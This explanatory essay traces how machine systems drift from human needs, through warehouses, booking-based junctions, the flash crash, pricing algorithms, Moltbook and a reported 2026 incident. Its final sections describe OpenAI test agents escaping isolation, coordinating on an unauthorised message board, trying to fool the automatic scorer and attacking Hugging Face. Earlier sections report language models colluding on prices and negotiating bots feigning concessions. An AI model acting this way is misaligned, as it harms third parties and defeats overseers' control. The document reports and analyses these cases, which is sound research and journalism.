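In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), the French philosopher of technology Gilbert Simondon gave an engineering reason why products might drift away from what individual people ask for. He described how the parts of a machine come to depend on one another. In early air-cooled engines, the cooling fins were like additions to a plain cylinder head and only cooled it. In later engines, the fins also stiffened the head against gas pressure. The metal could therefore be thinner, which helped it lose heat, but the head would buckle without the fins.

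An engine like this is better but leaves less room for changes to suit a customer. Simondon wrote that in industry "needs mold themselves onto the industrial technical object", whereas a craftsman fits the object to the need. Somebody who orders a customised car gets a standard engine and chassis with different trimmings, which make the car heavier and raise its centre of gravity.

Coordinated machines could drift in the same way. Once a warehouse's robots, shelves, lifts and software fit one another closely, widening an aisle so that a person can work there becomes expensive. Each further improvement may make that more expensive, and this can happen without anyone wishing people harm.

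But in the book's introduction, Simondon argues that the most advanced machines are open ones, which can respond to information from outside, and that a group of them needs a person as its permanent organiser. He compares this person to the conductor of an orchestra, whom the musicians need, rather than to an overseer of slaves. The person works among the machines as their coordinator and inventor.

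Simondon was describing the relation that people ought to have with machines, so an unattended warehouse doesn't refute him. A sceptic could still argue that software has already taken over much of the conducting, since a fleet manager with a reservation table coordinates a thousand robots, and some human orchestras play without a conductor. But besides keeping time, a conductor chooses how the piece should go. To do that he has to be able to hear the players, which Wiener's factory owner could not do.

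### Narrow aisles and empty seats

Complaints about systems "not designed for humans" often fail to distinguish between a system that wasn't built for human bodies and one that serves no purpose people want. Either can occur without the other. A dark warehouse may have no lights or heating and aisles too narrow to walk down, but it exists to get parcels to people. Forster's empty air-ships had cabins built for passengers, but flying them served no purpose people wanted.

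The term "human-centric" can blur the difference between serving people and being designed around them. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) predicted that "human-centric" traffic management would give way to systems designed for driverless cars. By "human-centric" they meant traffic control that suits human drivers. Bright signs, long gaps between green lights and generous following distances all allow for human eyesight and slow human reactions. A road without these features could still take people where they want to go.

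A design can safely ignore human bodies only where no people are present. An unlit warehouse does no harm while it is empty, but an unlit street is unsafe and also fails to serve the people who want to walk down it.

### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to put to any particular system:

1. **Who set the goal?** Somebody chose a goal for nearly every machine, so the answer has to cover more than that. Wiener's bottle factory had a goal that its owner had approved. What matters is whether the goal as written is the one that people wanted, and who can rewrite it.
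2. **Who benefits?** People can benefit without having any part in running a system, as Floridi points out. A good answer names them, because customers, staff and passers-by may fare very differently.
3. **Do human objections change what it does?** Somebody has to receive the objection in time and be able to act on it. Forster's committees received complaints and changed nothing.
4. **Can people stop it?** They need to know when to stop it, and they need to be able to bear the cost of doing without it.

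Being able to stop a system is different from being able to change it. A train passenger can pull the emergency handle but has no influence over the timetable. A patient with a pacemaker can ask a doctor to adjust it but might not survive if the doctor switched it off.

Nor does one bad answer condemn a system. The sanctuary for retired horses does badly only on the second question.

Even a program as seemingly harmless as a lift controller, which decides which call a lift answers next, needs a carefully chosen goal. Suppose one lift stands at the ground floor while ten people wait on the first floor and one woman waits on the tenth. If the lift collects the group first, they wait 10 seconds each and she waits 60, an average of about 15 seconds. If it collects her first, she waits 30 seconds and they wait 60 each, an average of about 57. A program that minimises the average wait will send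 the lift to the group first. If ten more people arrive on the first floor every time the lift comes free, the program will keep sending it there and never collect the woman on the tenth.

Computer scientists call this starvation, and the usual remedy is to limit how long anyone can wait. Pressing the button again will do nothing, but she can complain to the building manager, who can have an engineer set such a limit. She can also take the stairs, unless she uses a wheelchair, in which case stopping the lift would only strand her. So the harm done by stopping even a simple machine depends on who relies on it.

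The dark warehouse does well on most of these questions, since people still control it and benefit from it, and halting it would only delay some parcels. How much an objection counts depends on who makes it. A customer who complains about late deliveries can shop elsewhere, so the owner has a reason to listen. A neighbour kept awake by the lorries has no such leverage and may have to go to the council. And if the owner begins to stock only goods that the robots' grippers can hold, the machine's limits start to determine which products are sold, which is Arendt's complaint on a small scale.

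### The junction that takes bookings

Warehouse robots book squares of floor, and driverless cars could book squares of a road junction in much the same way. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, designed such a junction and tested it in simulation. Their basic version works like this:

1. A program in each car, the driver agent, sends a request ahead. It gives the car's arrival time, speed, lane and turn, along with its size and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
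2. A program at the junction, the intersection manager, divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
3. If the path needs a tile that another car has booked for that moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it books the tiles and sends a confirmation that includes how the car must accelerate on its way across.
4. A car without a booking may not enter. It slows down and asks again, after a pause of up to half a second.

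The manager gives each booking to the first car that requests it. If a message gets lost, the car has no confirmation and keeps out, so a fault in the radio link causes a delay rather than a crash. The manager also leaves a margin around each car in case it arrives slightly early or late.

An early version had an awkward fault. A car at the front of a lane might fail to get a booking while cars behind it booked the tiles that it needed, though they could not reach the junction until it moved. The designers dealt with this by estimating each car's distance from the junction as

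distance = arrival speed × time until arrival

After the manager turns down a car, it also turns down any request from farther back in the same lane until a car nearer the front has a booking. A car due to arrive in 4 seconds at 15 metres a second counts as 60 metres away. A car stopped at the line counts as zero metres away, so no car behind it can get a booking before it does.

Dresner and Stone report that bookings can cut delays to about a hundredth of those at traffic lights. In a simulation with three lanes from each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres a second, the average delay never rose much above a third of a second. The gain comes mostly from letting cars from different directions cross at the same time, with gaps small enough to frighten a human driver.

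A pedestrian cannot send the request, which has fields for the position of the axles and the maximum steering angle. In the basic version, the lights facing human road users are always red. Dresner and Stone wrote that this version would "fail spectacularly" if any human drivers turned up, leaving them at the junction indefinitely. A pedestrian who obeyed the signals would also be stuck.

Dresner and Stone's *Multiagent Traffic Management* assumed that programs control the cars. *Human-Usable and Emergency Vehicle–Aware Control Policies for Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2006) later proposed rules that people could use. In the 2008 version, ordinary traffic lights guide human drivers. When a lane has a green light, the intersection manager reserves every tile of the intersection that a car from that lane might use. Driverless cars can book the remaining tiles and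 may drive through a red light if they have a booking. Pedestrians and cyclists would get a standard push-button signal with enough time to cross, though the article describes this only briefly.

The push button is a sensible solution, but using it adds to the delay that the system is designed to keep low. Suppose a woman crosses six lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, at 1.2 metres a second, which takes her 17.5 seconds. At two cars a second, within the range Dresner and Stone tested, 35 cars arrive in that time. If a dozen of them wait 9 seconds each, her crossing adds 108 seconds of delay, whereas all 35 cars together would have lost about 12 seconds without her.

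Dresner and Stone defined delay as extra travel time for a vehicle. A woman waiting at the kerb to cross on foot is therefore not counted, however long she waits, and an engineer who wanted the best score would make her wait as long as possible. They also required that every vehicle should eventually cross, even if the others would be better off leaving it stranded. The design allows an engineer to extend this guarantee to people on foot, but somebody has to think of it. The junction works for the people in the cars and neglects the woman at the kerb because its designers chose to measure delay only for vehicles.

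Objections could change how the junction works if they reach whoever sets the manager's rules. The cars' programs have no information about how the manager chooses between requests, so a passenger couldn't find out from her car why it is waiting. For the same reason, a city could change the rules without altering the cars. Dresner and Stone made such a change for ambulances. While one is approaching, the manager gives bookings only to cars in lanes with an emergency vehicle, which clears the traffic in front of it.

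After a crash, the manager can signal cars to stay out, even if they have bookings. It can also imitate ordinary traffic lights, so a city could return to them without starting again. That would be much harder if the city had taken the lights down to save money. Simondon scorned car makers who removed the hand crank, a backup for starting the engine, and advertised the change as modern. The driver then depended entirely on the battery.

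### Whose machines are they?

*Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) discusses a design by Vasirani and Ossowski in which cars bid for bookings at a junction, and drivers who care more about their travel time can get preference. If they bid with money, a rich man who is slightly late for lunch could outbid a poor man on his way to hospital. This would be unfair to one person for the benefit of another, and describing the junction as a contest between people and machines would miss that.

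The main objection to talk of "machines against humans" is that it hides the people who own the machines. When a warehouse replaces its pickers with robots, the owner makes that decision and keeps whatever he saves on wages. The word "we" is also misleading, because a system can serve some people and not others. The family and the servants in Floridi's grand house were all human, but the house served the family.

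Wiener (1949) had made much the same point about factories in *The Machine Age*, an essay that sat unpublished in an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a researcher found it in 2012. In a passage that the website BeyondTHC reproduces from a New York Times article, he warned that combining the new machines with the way factories already valued people would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". On this view, the machines make an old relation between people much harsher, so a remedy that dealt only with the machines would miss the cause.

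Owners can lose control too. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the factory ruins its owner. Wiener also pointed out that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have run the affairs of duller Roman masters, who still legally owned them.

The reply is sound, but it leaves most of the objection unanswered. The pickers lose their jobs while the owner is in full control, and it wouldn't help them if he lost control later. The reply does mean that replacing a bad owner with a good one, or with the public, would not be enough. A city council could make the bottle factory's mistake as easily as a businessman could, by setting a crude target and checking the results too late.

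Owners can also lose control without making any mistake of that kind. Suppose two shops each use a program that sets prices based on the other shop's prices. Each owner understands her program, chose its goal and can switch it off, but neither chose the prices that the two programs produce together. An owner who switches hers off may lose her customers to the other shop.

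## What has happened when trading and pricing programs responded to one another?

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were in almost exactly the same position as those two shops, and their programs followed rules simple enough for an outsider to work out. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the case in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

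### The $23 million book

Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule makes sense if the rival's price stays fixed. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy. It had better customer feedback, so somebody might pay extra to buy from it, and it would need to charge enough to make a profit after buying profnath's copy.

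Together the two rules multiply the price in every round by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so the price grows by about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three days. On the second day Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate give about $23.7 million, and the price did peak on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. If it had started from an ordinary $135, it would have needed about 51 rounds to get there. At one round a day, that is seven weeks in which nobody at either business looked.

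If the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, the price after *n* rounds is the starting price times (*ab*)ⁿ. It grows without limit if *ab* is more than 1 and shrinks towards zero if *ab* is less than 1. Since profnath undercut by only 0.17%, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% was enough to make the price climb. For the price to settle at a sensible level, *ab* has to be below 1 and at least one rule has to include a fixed sum, such as the cost of the book. For example, if each round multiplied the price by 0.9 and added $10, the price would settle at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $100 wherever it started. A price ceiling would also have stopped the climb.

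On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97. Eisen took this to mean that somebody had finally noticed. The episode seems to have done no harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A year earlier, programs responding to one another had done damage in the US stock market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost roughly 1,000 points in about four and a half minutes, then recovered most of them in the next fifteen minutes. No economic news explained the fall or the recovery.

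Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their staffs published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited summary. Their account centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. Many of the trades came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very fast and rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts. In New York time, the afternoon went like this:

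- **By 2:30 p.m.** worries about European government debt had already pushed share prices down. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
- **At 2:32** a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no regard to price or time.
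- **From 2:41 to 2:44** high-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings. The price fell about 3%.
- **From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27** the same firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%.
- **At 2:45:28** the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

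The regulators' staffs called the rapid resale a "hot-potato" effect. Firms that pass the same contracts back and forth add volume without adding anyone who wants to keep them. A seller who ties his orders to volume, as the 9% rule did, is assuming that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and the sale took 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold a similar number of contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 took more than five hours.

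A simplified version of this loop has a stability condition much like the one for the book. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute. The program then sells contracts equal to 9% of that volume, so each contract sold leads to another 0.09 × *k*. If *k* is 5, that figure is 0.45, and total volume levels off at about 1.8 times what it would otherwise have been. If *k* is above about 11, volume would grow every minute. Real traders also reacted to the falling price, which this version leaves out.

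Duffy (2010), testifying to a Senate committee for the exchange, CME, said that just before the pause the E-mini's price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange had set its system to pause trading when trades would move the price more than six points, according to *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through.

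A person can hardly read a screen and decide anything in five seconds, so programs probably placed most of the orders that came in. Nobody at the exchange had to approve the pause, because people had set the limit beforehand and a machine applied it faster than they could have.

The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had automatic pauses of their own, and many of these were triggered at about the same time. Customers' orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Many of these had come from ordinary customers. Trades at half the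 2:40 price were not cancelled, because they fell short of the 60% cutoff.

A pause calmed the market when one exchange stopped all E-mini trading at once, but pauses did harm when firms withdrew one by one and left their customers trading against placeholder quotes.

### Who or what caused it

The regulators' staffs blamed the large sale in an already strained market and the way other programs reacted. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, largely agree. In a later version, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These firms were much more likely than ordinary market makers to take the last 100 contracts at a price just before it moved, which left slower traders with a worse price.

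In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets and suggest that arbitrage broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive, which keeps prices similar across markets and lets a big seller in one market reach buyers in others. According to their account for INSEAD Knowledge, the shares in which arbitrage first broke down were also the first to crash.

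Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think many people wanted to sell. This practice is called spoofing. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he ran the program for more than four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders made up 20–29% of all standing offers to sell. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders.

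Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, think it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao caused the crash. His program kept its orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and they found little or no relation between orders that far away and later prices. They accept the regulators' explanation of the fall but are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. At about the same time, a data feed began to label badly delayed price reports as late, which might have brought buyers back. They call this idea preliminary, and the pause may itself have been needed before the feed could be corrected.

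Sarao's guilt does not settle why the market fell. A person can break the law and add to the pressure on a market without being the reason it fell, and none of the other explanations rules out the rest. The dispute shows how hard it is to explain an event like this even with a record of every order. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the afternoon, and that researchers have no access to the programs that were trading.

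### The brakes that markets have now

US markets already had rules for halting all trading in 2010, but the fall did not trigger them. Today, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the limit is reached after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010, the main indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon before they dropped another 5–6%, so today's 7% limit would probably have stopped trading.

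Individual shares now have price bands around their average price over the previous five minutes. For a share that has averaged $40 and has a 5% band, no trade can go through below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchanges' own review, the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, found no need to recalibrate the bands.

These bands apply only during the regular trading day, and exchanges are about to stay open for most of the night. In August 2026 the SEC approved overnight bands in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), with an expected start on 6 December. Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. they will generally keep prices within 20% of the evening's reference prices. Trading in a share won't pause automatically when it hits its band, but the exchange that lists the share can halt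 it until the night session ends. Halts will therefore depend on a person's judgment at the hours when the fewest people are working.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Price bands catch sudden movements. They would do nothing about sellers whose programs slowly learn to keep prices high.

Pricing programs could keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day at a high price and €70 if they compete hard. One could cut its price and earn €130 today, but if the other responds with three days of hard competition, the first gains €30 and then loses €90. A program that learns from results may therefore keep its price high. Economists call this tacit collusion. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not high prices that rivals arrive at independently.

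Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would get there. Their simulated market usually had two sellers, each able to choose among 15 prices. Each program kept a score for every price it might charge, given the prices that both had charged in the round before. With 15 × 15 possible pairs of earlier prices, that made 3,375 scores. After each round it updated one of them:

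new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs tried prices at random at first, and did so less and less often as they went on. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

In the main version, with costs at 1, the price would have been about 1.47 under full competition and about 1.92 under a monopoly. The programs typically earned around 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made over full competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. With four sellers instead of two, the share of extra profit fell to a little over half.

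The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, 400,000 rounds would take about 1,100 years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how the method works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, suggested instead that such results may arise because programs stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Customers would be overcharged under either explanation, but the remedy would differ.

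Evidence from real petrol stations strengthened the worry. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of stations using it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor after they apparently adopted the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. A 2020 version of the study put that rise at 28%, and it began about a year after both had switched.

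The comparison with isolated stations is the strongest part of this evidence. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, isolated stations should have gained as well. The delay also fits the idea that either the programs or the managers needed time to learn. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not inspect it, so they could not show that it had learned to punish price cuts.

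### Language models as sellers

A language model can skip the long training because it has already learned from a great deal of text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into a market like Calvano's for 300 rounds. Each copy received its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and notes it had written in earlier rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. They rose further when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In their notes, the models gave avoiding a price war as a reason to keep prices up. A shop owner could easily write instructions that stress long-run profit without knowing that they would raise her customers' prices.

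In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a simulated market where both buyers and sellers name prices. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and some models colluded more readily than others. Supervision and pressure from people in authority also affected how much they colluded.

In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, described a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its three competitors, $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and they went along. Among human shopkeepers, this would be illegal price-fixing. But the model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance,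 and Andon Labs saw signs that it knew it was in a simulation. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do in a real shop with more careful instructions.

Most of these experiments also make collusion easier than it would be in a real market, because the sellers are few and often identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. Similar models kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one seller put less weight on future profit than the other, and to 7% when one had less data. Adding more sellers also undermined collusion, but using models of different sizes did not, because one model tended to lead on price and the other to follow. On this evidence, collusion is a greater concern in a town whose two petrol stations buy the same software than in a marketplace where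 fifty sellers each use different software.

People set the goals in all of these cases and could have stopped the programs. The bookseller profnath reset its price, and the exchange had a way to pause trading. Profnath's owner had good reason to correct a price that no customer would pay. A petrol station's owner can also switch off her pricing software, but she doesn't want to, because she earns more while it keeps prices up. Drivers who pay the higher prices can't switch it off, so they depend on a competition authority, which may find no agreement to prosecute.

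## What do AI agents do when they communicate among themselves?

Most of the sellers in those experiments could respond to one another only through prices. AI agents that can write messages can surprise people in far more ways, and three cases have made headlines since 2017: two Facebook chatbots, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, and a group of OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers. Closer investigation showed that the chatbots and Moltbook were less alarming than first reported, while the break-in was more alarming.

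### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

At the end of July 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two bots for inventing a language. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had already published the experiment in June in *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper from Facebook's AI laboratory.

Two programs received the same list of books, hats and balls and had to exchange messages to agree on how to divide them. Each program had its own private point values for the items, but the whole pile was always worth 10 points to each. If they failed to agree, both scored zero.

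Suppose two programs have to divide three books, two hats and a ball. For the first program, a book is worth 1 point, a hat 3 and the ball 1. For the second, a book is worth 2 points, a hat 0 and the ball 4. If the first takes the hats and the second takes the rest, they score 6 and 10. If they swap shares, they score 4 and 0. Both programs can therefore do better by finding out what each item is worth to the other.

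The bots first learned by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people whom the researchers had paid to bargain online. They then practised against another program, which reinforced whatever wording earned more points. They got no points for good English. If both programs kept changing, an odd phrase could survive as long as the partner responded to it usefully, even if no person could understand it.

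In the Fast Company article *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (Wilson, 2017), Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. In the exchange that newspapers reprinted, one bot kept repeating "to me". This may have been a crude code, like the lights of the robots that evolved their own signals, but it isn't clear that the repetitions meant anything.

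The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they considered the drift a defect. Their paper mentions in passing that they stopped one of the two programs from changing after the imitation stage, so the other had to keep using language that worked with a partner that had learned from people. Batra complained publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. If it were, he wrote, researchers would be shutting down AI every time they stopped a job on a computer.

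The same paper also reports that some bots asked for items that were worth nothing to them and later gave these up as if making a concession. They negotiated in readable English, but a person could have followed every word and still misunderstood what the bot was trying to get.

### Moltbook's first days

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post on it. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act as a permanent assistant on its owner's devices. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called "Crustafarianism", declaring humanity obsolete and apparently developing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

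Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, measured whether agents on Moltbook were holding conversations. He collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 agents from the site's first three and a half days. Nearly 95% of posts drew at least one comment, and half of the first comments arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply.

A comment on a post has a depth of 1, a reply to that comment has a depth of 2, and so on. The average depth on Moltbook was 1.07, and no thread went deeper than 5. On Reddit, human threads commonly reach 10 or more once a conversation develops. When one Moltbook agent replied to another, the chance that the other had ever replied to it was only about 20%, compared with 30–70% in some human networks.

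By some other measures, the agents look more sociable. Any two connected agents were, on average, fewer than three links apart. But Holtz points out that short chains also arise in networks that aren't social, and a few accounts that reply to everybody would be enough to produce them. Half the agents replied to no more than one other agent. More than a third of all messages were exact copies of another message, and one of the most common, an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times. Agents opened 4,532 communities, but only 486 ever received a post.

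The short period may explain part of this. About half of the posts and comments date from 30 January, and Holtz's data end the next morning. An agent that checked the site every four hours would have had only a few chances to answer a reply. But later data look similar. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found prominent hubs and low reciprocity in a dataset with 122,438 posts, running to 4 February. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, researchers who examined about 290,000 posts and more than 1.8 million comments called the site "socially hollow".

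### Who was writing the posts?

It is doubtful that Moltbook is a society of agents with no human users in the loop, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as one. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found the site's database unprotected. The database showed that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed belonged to roughly 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 agents each. Journalists also found that people could post directly as any agent.

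Li tried to tell the two kinds of posts apart by their rhythm. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and the agent then reads the site and may post. A person can tell an agent to post at any time. Regular gaps between posts therefore suggest that the agent was running by itself, and irregular gaps suggest that somebody was prompting it. Li's measure is the coefficient of variation:

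variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An account whose posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart has the same average gap, 4 hours, as one whose posts are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 15.6 hours apart, but the first scores about 0.2 and the second about 1.7. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting, and anything between as ambiguous.

A revised version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) covers 55,932 agents over fourteen days. It classifies 15.3% of active agents as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, and the remaining 30% or so could be either. The first version labeled 26.5% of classifiable accounts as autonomous, so the share depends a good deal on the data and the sorting rules.

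In the first version, Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Three of these accounts posted at irregular intervals, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly autonomous. Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories, but four classifiable accounts are weak evidence for this. If 26.5% of accounts are autonomous, four picked at random will include no autonomous accounts about 29% of the time. Better evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never been on the site.

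Li also examined what happened after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and every agent needed its owner to reconnect it. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's interpretation, since owners who prompt their agents by hand would probably notice an outage sooner. Other checks supported the interpretation only weakly. For example, owners with no Twitter followers controlled 18.3% of the most regular accounts and 28.5% of the most irregular ones.

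Timing is also a poor guide to where an idea came from. If an owner writes in an agent's settings that it is the prophet of a lobster religion, the agent will preach every four hours without further help, and Li's method would class it as autonomous. An agent with an unreliable internet connection might post at odd times and seem to be prompted by a person. Li acknowledges that technical trouble and differences in agents' configured personalities could disrupt the timing of posts.

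Moltbook is weak evidence for the worry that people become unnecessary. Its agents had no common task, and they answered one another too rarely to have divided one up. The most striking coordination Li found was a bot farm in which four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. When the outage disconnected the agents, they stayed disconnected until people let them back in.

### The attack on Hugging Face

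The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did have a common task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but the agents found ways around this, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

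OpenAI's agents at first seemed to have broken in to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI reported this motive, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The company then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

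Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the Hugging Face attack as much larger than a theft of answers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had authorised and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately.

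About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The agents communicated very differently from those on Moltbook. Excluding files, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages, nearly 25,000 of which named a particular recipient.

### How the agents divided the work

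Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use did not let anyone in. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its programs. These agents looked for ways to pass anyway, and they had a reason to work together, because a trick that fooled the automatic scorer for one task would probably fool it for all of them.

One agent became the main organiser. It joined about ten hours after the board began and received a file of research from the agent that had set the board up. It wrote that it should delegate, "not own everything", then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this organiser.

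The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not answer messages. A teammate that had a copy checked what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. The rules did not always work well. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, took the silence as consent, and went ahead.

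Agents pick up useful habits by copying one another. One agent set up a mailbox to receive messages, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own. This one was used, and within a day other agents were copying the arrangement. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

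Some experiments were likely to ruin the run of the agent that carried them out, so the organiser appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, finds the agents' "rational sacrifice" for the group especially striking.

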